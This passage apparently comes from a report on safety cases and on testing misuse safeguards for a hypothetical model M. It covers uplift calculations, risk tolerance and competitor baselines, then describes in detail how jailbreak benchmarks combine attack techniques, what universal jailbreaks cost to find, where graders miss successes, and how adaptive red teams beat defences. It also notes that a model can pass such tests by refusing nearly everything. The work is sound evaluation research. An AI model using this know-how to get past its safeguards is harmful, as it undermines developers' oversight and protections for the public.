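The yearly risk without the assistant is *aD* ∫ *s*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, which is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success. (The formula printed in the paper has the unguarded assistant's curve here, evidently a slip, since the definitions call for the curve with no assistant.) The risk with the guarded assistant has the same form but uses a third curve, *s*₂, which the developer gets by delaying the unguarded one:

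*s*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *s*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers, which takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. An attacker who gives up on day 40 never reaches that chance of success. The safeguards therefore lower the risk a great deal if most attackers give up within weeks, but very little if most would carry on for a year.

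The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The formula can make the uplift negative because it assumes that attackers keep sending requests however long each one takes. Real attackers would go back to working without the assistant, so a careful developer would treat a negative uplift as zero.

If the uplift is below the threshold, the developer may release the assistant, but it keeps the red team working and commits to correcting any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. They define a universal jailbreak as a simple procedure that turns any question into an input the assistant answers as it would without safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers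 still need time to use the help. A month would be far too slow if attackers could cause the harm within days.

The safety case uses this evidence to support three main claims: the assistant adds no serious risk by any other route, the risk by this route stays below the threshold as long as the developer follows its procedures, and the safeguards will stay in place. The second claim depends on the most supporting claims, including that the harmful requests represent what attackers would ask and that the assistant behaves in testing as it does in use.

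Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make them all cautious. For example, it assumes that a fixed number of attempts start evenly through the year and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They also think a case based on this calculation is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or where the harm comes quickly. That is a problem for M's developer if a handful of good answers could complete an attack on a computer network.

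### The limit for model M

A simpler version of the calculation is enough to show how the parts fit together. It treats each group as either getting past M's safeguards, and then having the unguarded model, or getting nothing from M. The developer assumes the following invented figures:

- 50 groups a year attempt a severe cyberattack;
- each has a 0.1% chance of success unaided, and a 1% chance with the unguarded model;
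- the developer will tolerate 0.05 added successes a year, or one every twenty years.

Without M, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year. If every group had the unguarded model, it would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If only a share *p* of groups gets past the safeguards, M adds

50 × (0.01 − 0.001) × *p* = 0.45*p*

successes a year. This stays within the tolerance if *p* is at most 0.05/0.45, or about 11%.

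This limit is less lax than it may look. It lets one group in nine through, but 99 groups in 100 fail at the attack itself even with the unguarded model. If the developer states its claim about carrying out an attack with M's help rather than about finding a jailbreak, the matching limit is 11% of 1%, or about 0.11% per group. The limit is still generous in another respect, because it allows M to double the number of successful attacks.

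The developer estimates *p* through red teaming. If one in nine comparable teams got working help within 200 hours, M would be right at the limit. An estimate from a limited number of tests is uncertain, so the developer needs a result well below that limit.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the new limit on *p*. "None" means that M would stay within the tolerance even without safeguards.

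| Input (starting value) | One tenth | Half | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (50) | None | 22% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Success chance with unguarded M (1%) | None | 25% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Success chance unaided (0.1%) | 10.1% | 10.5% | 12.5% | None |
| Tolerated added successes (0.05) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 22% | None |

An attacker's chance of success with the unguarded model has the largest effect on how strong the safeguards must be, though only slightly larger than that of the number of attempts or the risk tolerance. The chance of success without the model hardly matters until it approaches the chance with it.

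The table leaves out the possibility that M's release would encourage more groups to try, which matters more than any doubling in the table. The calculation, like the uplift model, holds the number of attempts at 50. If the number rose to 80, the extra 30 groups would add 0.03 successes a year even without any help from M, and the limit on *p* would fall to 2.8%. Doubling the attempts to 100 would use up the whole tolerance, and no safeguard on M could be strong enough.

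### What anyone knows about the inputs

Most of the inputs are expert judgements, and a large experiment gives some reason to distrust them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to have the internet without AI tools and 77 to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

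Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, a large benefit that the trial did not find.

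The study did find signs of a smaller effect. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

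If M multiplied a group's chances by 1.42 instead of ten, even the unguarded model would add only 0.021 successes a year, which is within the tolerance. If it multiplied them by 2.62, *p* could be as high as 62%. But M's developer can't simply apply these ratios. The trial involved novices in a laboratory, not a skilled group attacking networks, and so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

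The number of attempts is no easier to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and review by specialists. The researchers also checked one cybersecurity reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to assess, along with the reasons given for them. M's developer could check its own experts this way, but it would have little history to start from for attacks that have rarely or never happened.

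Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. Suppose M's experts will say only that there are between 20 and 200 attempts a year, and that the unguarded model gives a success chance between 0.3% and 3%. M needs no safeguards at the low end of these ranges, but at the high end *p* must be below 0.9%. But a developer that always takes the high end risks what Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf", and may hold back a useful model because it multiplied several unlikely assumptions together. The ranges still help M decide what to research first, since a better estimate of what the unguarded model adds would help more here than a better estimate of what attackers can do without it.

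### A tolerance that nobody has agreed

Someone must still choose how much harm to tolerate, even with perfect knowledge of the attackers. Other industries have made this choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which don't account for how likely harm is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies are often left to decide how much risk to tolerate.

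M's tolerance of 0.05 a year would seem very high in either industry. If the developer adopted a tolerance of one in 10,000 a year, the limit on *p* would drop to 0.022%, or about one group in 4,500, and no practical amount of red teaming could show that M met it. The comparison is loose, since one limit concerns deaths and the other cyberattacks, but it suggests how much the required strength of the safeguards depends on a tolerance that M's developer chose for itself.

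Even without an agreed figure, a developer should at least publish the risk it will tolerate until a regulator sets a limit, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Outsiders can't dispute a tolerance, or an assumption about attackers, that the developer hasn't stated. Many safety standards also require companies to keep reducing a tolerable risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so if an easy change would bring *p* from 8% to 3%, M's developer should make it even though 8% is within the limit.

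### Added risk, compared with what?

The calculation for M counts only its marginal risk, meaning the successes M adds to those that would happen anyway. This depends on the baseline. The 0.1% chance assumes a group without modern AI models. If a rival had already released a poorly guarded model with which groups succeed 0.6% of the time, the unguarded M would add only 0.4 percentage points, and the limit on *p* would rise to 25%. If the rival's model were as useful to attackers as M, M would add nothing and, by this reasoning, would need no safeguards.

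Strong safeguards on a model burden legitimate users and achieve little if attackers can go elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal net risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

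The dispute is mainly about using competitors as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such a baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change publicly and stay more protective than that competitor.

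Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check such conditions. A developer would have to measure a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and even Anthropic's tests of its own Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with either alone. For accidents such as bad health advice, risk grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the risk even if its model is no more capable than the first company's.

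The more serious worry is that small increases add up. If each new model may add 0.05 successes a year to a baseline that includes earlier models, ten releases can raise the total from 0.05 to 0.55 without any developer exceeding its tolerance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a marginal-risk clause in one company's policy because it makes the company's tolerance depend on other companies, when the company should have set it beforehand.

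A blunter forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares the practice to a virus laboratory excusing its poor security by pointing to another laboratory's. It also argues that a developer can get any increase in risk approved by splitting it into smaller steps. The post claimed that, with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times lower than the total, but a commenter showed that it could be much lower. In the commenter's example, three reckless developers together create an 89% chance of catastrophe and two create 86%, so the third adds under three points. The poster accepted the correction. These smaller marginal risks make the ratchet worse, because each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds little to what the other two would do.

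A fixed baseline stops the ratchet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches. It calls it inappropriate to compare the model with every other model on the market, since some already lack sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's capability threshold for biology also uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. M's developer keeps its 0.1% fixed for the same reason. It can still report the second figure, measured against current models, to show how much good its safeguards do while models with weaker safeguards are available. That figure may justify putting effort into other defences, but the developer shouldn't use it to raise the limit on *p*.

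### What safety engineers object to

Even with good inputs, a calculation like M's is only part of a safety case, and specialists in other industries find AI safety cases thin. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept the aim of these cases but argue that AI researchers use the name without much of the method. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished system. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting one of its claims with evidence but no argument connecting the two. At worst, a safety case with these flaws is "paper safety", a document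 that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

Clymer and colleagues' example avoids part of this criticism because red teaming and the duty to correct problems continue after release. But it starts with an assistant that already has dangerous capabilities. An appendix mentions filtering the training data or removing dangerous knowledge after training, and notes doubts about whether either works, but the safety case relies on neither. For several important claims, including that the uplift model's inputs are conservative, it lists only expert assessment as evidence. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a real developer would have to say who the experts were, what they knew and where they disagreed.

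Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and lose value when risks are numerous or hard to model. Safety cases also can't rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety, and better drafting wouldn't fix either problem. The weak point in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is the claim that no other route to harm matters. If attackers found one that did, the conclusion could be wrong even if every number in the uplift model were right.

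Feakins and colleagues want to repair safety cases rather than abandon them, and M's developer could adopt some of their remedies. It could start the safety case before training, record which hazards it considered, and ask whether M needs all of its skill at attacking networks. If a change in training halved what the unguarded model adds, from 0.9 to 0.45 percentage points, the limit on *p* would double to 22%.

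### Deciding without exact numbers

A developer that can't defend a figure for each input can still reason about the result. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards allow qualitative measures, and that a numerical score can hide uncertainty by seeming more precise than it is. Clymer and colleagues would use the uplift model only when the result isn't clear-cut. If experts agree that jailbreaking the assistant takes more time than its answers save, the developer can make a good argument for release without having to estimate the number of attempts.

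The calculation also works backwards from the tolerance. If red-teamers get past M's safeguards within 200 hours nearly every time, *p* is close to 1, and M stays within its tolerance only if there are at most five attempts a year or if the unguarded model raises a group's chance of success from 0.1% to no more than 0.2%. Experts who can't choose between 0.5% and 2% may still be confident that the true figure is above 0.2%, which is enough to reject the release.

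A qualitative case has to specify the assumption its conclusion depends on and the evidence that would overturn that assumption. A critic can check "Few groups will persist beyond a month, and we will reopen the decision if account records show otherwise", but not "The residual risk is moderate". A qualitative case can't settle whether a failure rate of 5% or 15% is good enough. If M's red-team results fall in that range, its developer has to defend its numbers or strengthen the safeguards until the answer no longer depends on them.

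## Running cheap standardised tests

The developer can run a static test, which is mostly automatic, before paying skilled people to attack M for hundreds of hours. This test can't measure *p*, the share of groups that would get past M's safeguards, because its attacks are fixed, while a group attacking M would learn from refusals. But it can quickly show that the safeguards are too weak for release.

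If every model faces the same attacks, the test also shows how developers' safeguards compare. GovAI points out that there is no agreed way to make that comparison. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of its own test, that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor. That shows whether the safeguards have improved, but improved safeguards can still be easy to break.

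### Building the test

A static test needs harmful requests, attacks to apply to them, a grader to judge the answers, and a pass mark. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards (Timm et al., July 2026) shows how to combine these parts.

An answer counts against the safeguards only if they should have blocked the request, so the choice of requests matters. FAR.AI uses 360 requests, 72 in each of its five domains. Half are technical questions whose content is dangerous whatever the asker's purpose, and half openly state a harmful aim. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question to check whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond ordinary dual-use research, and whether anyone could reword it to sound innocent. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with industrial practice. Timm and colleagues also asked the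 four main models they tested to classify every request. In all but one of the 1,440 cases, the model labelled the request harmful or refused to consider it.

The simplest static test sends the requests without any attack, and even this can expose failures. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only 40% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions. FAR.AI sent each of its requests ten times in plain form. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen. Nearly all the failures in FAR.AI's main test therefore came from the attacks.

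FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the others strengthen it, disguise it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work and leaving out weak ones. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

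An AI model then grades each answer on how fully it complies, whether it addresses the original request, and how much of the harmful content on a prepared checklist it contains. An answer counts as a success for the attacker only if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third. The checklist threshold is lower because an answer can be dangerous without covering every item.

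Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests would take 540,000 conversations per model, so FAR.AI screens the attacks first. It tries each one on eight requests per domain and drops it from any domain where it works on fewer than four. It then tries the remaining attacks on 24 requests, and those that work on at least half go on to all 72. An attack that works on at least 54 of the 72 counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. This screening loses few strong attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, if the eight requests are a fair sample.

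### What FAR.AI found

The four models fell into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Based on the number of failed attacks, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the last two models this way, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,000.

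Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks tended to do best against the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. A random search can therefore show a developer where to focus its red team, although it greatly understates what a knowledgeable attacker would achieve.

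The results also varied by domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on either of the weaker models. The expert-guided attacks had produced ten for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, so its developer seems to have strengthened its biology safeguards. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor. A developer can't assume that a new version will do at least as well as the old one.

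The test was cheap to run. If the costs in the table are simple averages, the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the cost per jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. The cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards is given as $24 in FAR.AI's announcement and $206 in a table in the full report. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure is the cost for an attacker who tries one attack after another until one proves reliable, with near-copies of an attack counted as partly the same discovery. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the labour of building it and any accounts the attacker might lose.

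These results apply to models current in July 2026. FAR.AI has promised to test new releases and revise the standard, but it does not appear to have published a second version by early December.

### What a failure or a pass permits

Suppose the test finds a universal jailbreak for M's cyber safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The group in M's claim has $20,000 and 200 hours, and it can read the same forums as FAR.AI. The developer would have to assume that *p* is close to 1. Using the developer's figures, which are invented for this example, M would then add about 0.45 successful attacks a year, nine times what the developer will tolerate. The developer shouldn't release M in that configuration, and it doesn't need to pay for weeks of red teaming to confirm the result.

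The weaknesses may also be fairly easy to fix. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against each class. A developer that fails the tests would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably do more.

A failure is evidence about the safeguards, not a direct measure of risk, partly because FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were correct. Earlier research found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". If M's answers were confidently wrong, the jailbreak would be less useful to the group. M's developer could ask specialists to check a sample, but the results probably won't be very reassuring, because Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

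A pass supports a much narrower conclusion. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its standard leaves out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because searching for each one against a live model would cost too much across so many attacks and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. These are also the attacks M's group would use. A pass therefore lets M's developer move on to adaptive red teaming, but gives it almost no information about whether *p* is below 11%.

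### Measuring the drop instead of counting jailbreaks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports how much safety a model loses under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The tester first sends harmful requests in plain form and records the share of safe responses. It then applies widely known jailbreaks to the requests and grades the responses with the same grader. The "resilience gap" is the difference:

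resilience gap = safe share without attacks − safe share under attack

If a model responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 80% of attacked ones (invented figures), its gap is 15 percentage points. Goel and colleagues suggest that before release, a company set a maximum gap for each type of hazard, and that it add new safeguards and test again if the model's gap is larger.

The gap separates two problems that a single score would mix up. A model that answers harmful requests even without an attack needs better basic training, while one that fails only under attack needs stronger defences against jailbreaks. But the gap is misleading on its own. A model that responds safely to 60% of plain requests and 55% of attacked ones has a gap of only five points, though it is far more dangerous than the model in the first example. A release rule therefore also needs to set a minimum share of safe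 responses under attack.

Version 0.5 was a draft to show that the method worked. It covered only open-weight models and didn't name them in the results, so nobody could use it to compare the leading hosted models. MLCommons planned a full version 1.0 for early 2026. In February it published version 0.7, which it said was "not a Benchmark release" and which classifies attacks by how they work, putting each in exactly one category. Testers can use this scheme to show that their attacks cover the known types, which matters because a thousand variants of one trick may be a weaker test than fifty different tricks. MLCommons does not seem to have released a finished benchmark by December.

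### A score for each attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers many more models. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, has tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 of them with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The tracker reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan tested after their release in November.

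These figures don't show how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. A break on one attempt may yield a single answer, whereas FAR.AI's measure requires one attack to work on most of a domain. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, about 50 at a 1.4% success rate, or 12 at 5.7%, would give an even chance of at least one break. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

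The number of attempts also varies within the tracker. Its results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and an open Nvidia model did worst, at 94.3%. The 2.3% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4%, because both the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

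Gray Swan also tests models privately for the developers it ranks, which gives it a possible conflict of interest. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its tracker is more useful to M's developer for comparing M with recent competitors than as a pass mark. If M scored worse than similar models, that would be a reason to investigate, but a better score wouldn't show that M was safe enough, because all the models could be inadequate.

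### Developers learn the test

A fixed test becomes easier once developers know what is in it, because they can block the exact wording of an attack without fixing the weakness behind it. FAR.AI expects developers to have patched widely shared prompts already, so it rewrites public techniques instead of copying them. It also gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could improve their security. That was responsible, but a developer that later passes a test using the same 1,500 attacks may have blocked only those attacks.

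MLCommons' draft has a similar weakness. Its requests come from a practice set that developers may use while building their models, and its attacks are already public. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, lists its *Adversarial Robustness* ranking, which is based on 1,000 fixed prompts, as out of use since January 2025. It keeps some of the prompts in a newer test private, and Gray Swan does the same with the contents of its benchmarks. Secrecy keeps the prompts out of training data but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are good.

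M's developer can reduce the problem by drawing a new random sample from the 100 million combinations for each test, and by hiding the expert-guided attacks from the team that builds the safeguards. If M resists the old sample but fails on the new one, the developer has patched particular prompts. If M resists both, its safeguards probably work against the 67 techniques, though an attacker may know one that isn't among them.

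### One successful attack disappears in an average

Suppose one of 1,500 attacks works on 80% of requests and the others never work. The average success rate is about 0.05%, so a developer could truthfully report that M responded safely 99.95% of the time, even though an attacker needs only the one attack that works. FAR.AI avoids this error by judging each attack separately and never pooling results across domains. A developer that uses an average, including a resilience gap, should publish the result for the most successful attack beside it.

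Counting universal jailbreaks can hide failures too. If three attacks each worked on a different third of the requests, an attacker could combine them to succeed on every request, but the count would be zero because no single attack would come near the 75% threshold. M's developer should therefore also report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

Summaries for the public can omit this distinction. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests without a jailbreak.

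### The grader misses successful attacks

To check its automated grader, FAR.AI had members of its red team label 600 answers by hand. The grader agreed with them on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly marked 2.3% of the harmless answers as successful attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Those figures slightly overstate how well the grader did. At first it agreed with the labels on 86% of answers and missed 28.5% of successes. The reviewers then rechecked the 84 disagreements, without knowing which verdict was the grader's, and changed 18 of the labels. They didn't recheck the cases where the grader and the first label agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate.

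The two kinds of grading error affect a release decision differently. With false alarms, an attack that never worked would be expected to score one or two out of 72, or five or six in chemistry, where false alarms were most common. Those scores are far below 54, so grading errors can't plausibly explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

Missed successes are a bigger problem, because they make it easier for a model to pass. If the grader missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold, and one that worked on 90% would fall below it. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only 67%. The errors can't be that evenly spread, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold in biology. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also blocked most plain biology requests before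 the model could respond, so their better results there are probably at least partly real. Still, FAR.AI's counts are probably too low.

The grader's miss rate for well-defended models is unknown. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two developers that did best. Review found no successful attacks among the 200, so they can't be used to measure how often the grader misses one. Timm and colleagues say that the grader's errors don't affect the comparison between models. That seems right when the grader found no successful attacks on one model and hundreds on another, but it is less reassuring for a developer that wants to rely on a score of zero.

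MLCommons sets its grader to avoid marking unsafe answers as safe, even if that produces more false alarms. That is the better setting for a test used to decide whether M goes any further, because people reviewing the flagged answers can catch false alarms but will never see a successful attack that the grader marked safe. MLCommons also advises checking the grader separately for each family of attacks, since it can score well overall and still regularly misjudge one type. M's developer could have people read a random sample of the answers marked safe, with extra samples from attacks that nearly reached the threshold.

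### The wrong system, or a useless one

A pass applies only to the system that the testers attacked. FAR.AI sent text through each developer's programming interface and gave the models no tools, so its results are weak evidence of how the same model would hold up as an agent that runs code and reads web pages. They also don't show whether monitoring would have caught the attacker a week later. In most of its tests, FAR.AI ran the models at or near their highest levels of reasoning, because longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. A product that uses less reasoning to save money could be easier to break than the model that passed.

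Hosted systems can also change without announcement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores on its refusal test change from day to day, which it takes as evidence that developers are adjusting their safeguards. The version tested before launch may also differ from the one released. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether developers ran their final safety evaluations on the version they released, and for some developers it found no mention of this.

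M's developer should therefore run the test on the exact configuration it intends to launch and record the model version, safeguard settings and date. A run costs only a few thousand dollars, so the developer should repeat the test after any change to the model or safeguards rather than rely on an old result.

Finally, a model can pass by refusing nearly everything. FAR.AI's standard contains only harmful requests, so a system that blocked all of biology would do very well on its biology section. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, pairs each prompt with a harmless one on a related subject and scores both dangerous answers and wrongful refusals. M's developer needs a similar check, because security researchers who can't get ordinary questions answered will ask for looser classifiers. If the developer agrees, it will release a configuration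 that never passed the test.

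## Running adaptive red teaming

Model M's developer now needs people to attack M the way the group in its claim would, adapting to each refusal. The results are direct evidence about *p*, the share of such groups that would get past M's safeguards, but these results depend heavily on whom the developer hires, what it tells them and how long it lets them work.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much static and adaptive results can differ. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences for language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after trying a fixed list of known attacks or generic attack software. For each defence, the team instead chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and then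 tuned it. Some of the attackers were programs that learn from each attempt, and the others were more than 500 people competing online.

| How the defence works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt (three defences) | Over 95% against each |
| Training the model on known attacks (three) | 96% against one, every time against the other two |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks (four) | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
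| A hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about (two) | Up to 95% against one, every time against the other |

One training-based defence let through only 2% of attacks on a static benchmark, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same tasks.

M's developer can't apply these percentages to its own product. Ten of the twelve tests concerned prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and the researchers mostly attacked each defence in isolation, whereas M has several layers of defence and its developer bans accounts. The researchers also used a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how hard that would be. But Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero static scores were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

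### Choosing the attackers

On a subset of the defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, as a group, succeeded every time. The group succeeded if any one participant did, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant is better than the program. It does suggest that a developer who relies on programs alone will miss attacks that people would find.

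To test its safeguards, a developer can hire specialist firms, ask a government institute, or offer a bounty to anyone who breaks them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private organisations and AISI. OpenAI had worked with its outside testers over many launches, so they already knew its rules and safeguards. But testers who return for every launch may keep looking where they found weaknesses before. A bounty brings in new people with other ideas, but the developer has less control over how skilled they are and how long they persist.

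M's developer uses both. It also hires cybersecurity specialists, because someone who can get past a classifier may not be able to tell whether the resulting attack code works. It keeps the hired teams apart because *p* is a share of groups, so it needs to see how often small teams succeed on their own. If all the testers pooled their notes, the developer would learn only whether one large group could succeed.

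### Giving testers knowledge instead of time

Outside testers often know much more about the safeguards than a criminal would. OpenAI gave its testers a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' verdicts as they came in and the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous content. AISI also got the exact wording of the policies.

The main reason to show testers how M's safeguards work is to save time. M's group has a year to work, and many other people will be attacking M in that year, but the developer wants to finish testing in weeks. A tester who can see which layer blocked a request, and why, needn't spend days guessing. Details of the safeguards can also leak, and if the safeguards hold only because outsiders don't know how they work, they could fail as soon as someone finds out.

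Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a defence helps an attacker, using one defence that depends on a prompt hidden from the attacker. Their search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The defence was already weak, so keeping the prompt secret added very little protection.

For M, the hard part is estimating how long an attacker would need from how long a tester took. Suppose a team with inside knowledge breaks M in 40 hours. If that knowledge makes the work five times faster (an invented ratio), an outside group would need 200 hours, exactly the budget in M's claim. If the ratio is twenty, the outside group would need 800 hours and would run out of time. The developer can estimate the ratio by giving some teams only what an ordinary customer gets and comparing their times with those of the teams with inside knowledge.

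Teams with inside knowledge are better at finding weaknesses to fix, and their failure is stronger evidence in M's favor than a failure by outsiders. But their successes don't refute a claim about what a group without their access can do. To estimate *p*, M's developer needs teams with the same access as customers.

### How long experts take

The best-known figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It defines a strong universal jailbreak as one that gets forbidden information across a range of requests, about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took over 7 hours, roughly forty times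 as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute has eventually jailbroken every system it has tested, including this one.

Progress looks much less impressive outside biology. AISI's Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He also reports that jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. M's developer is worried about cyberattacks, so it shouldn't be reassured by the biology figures.

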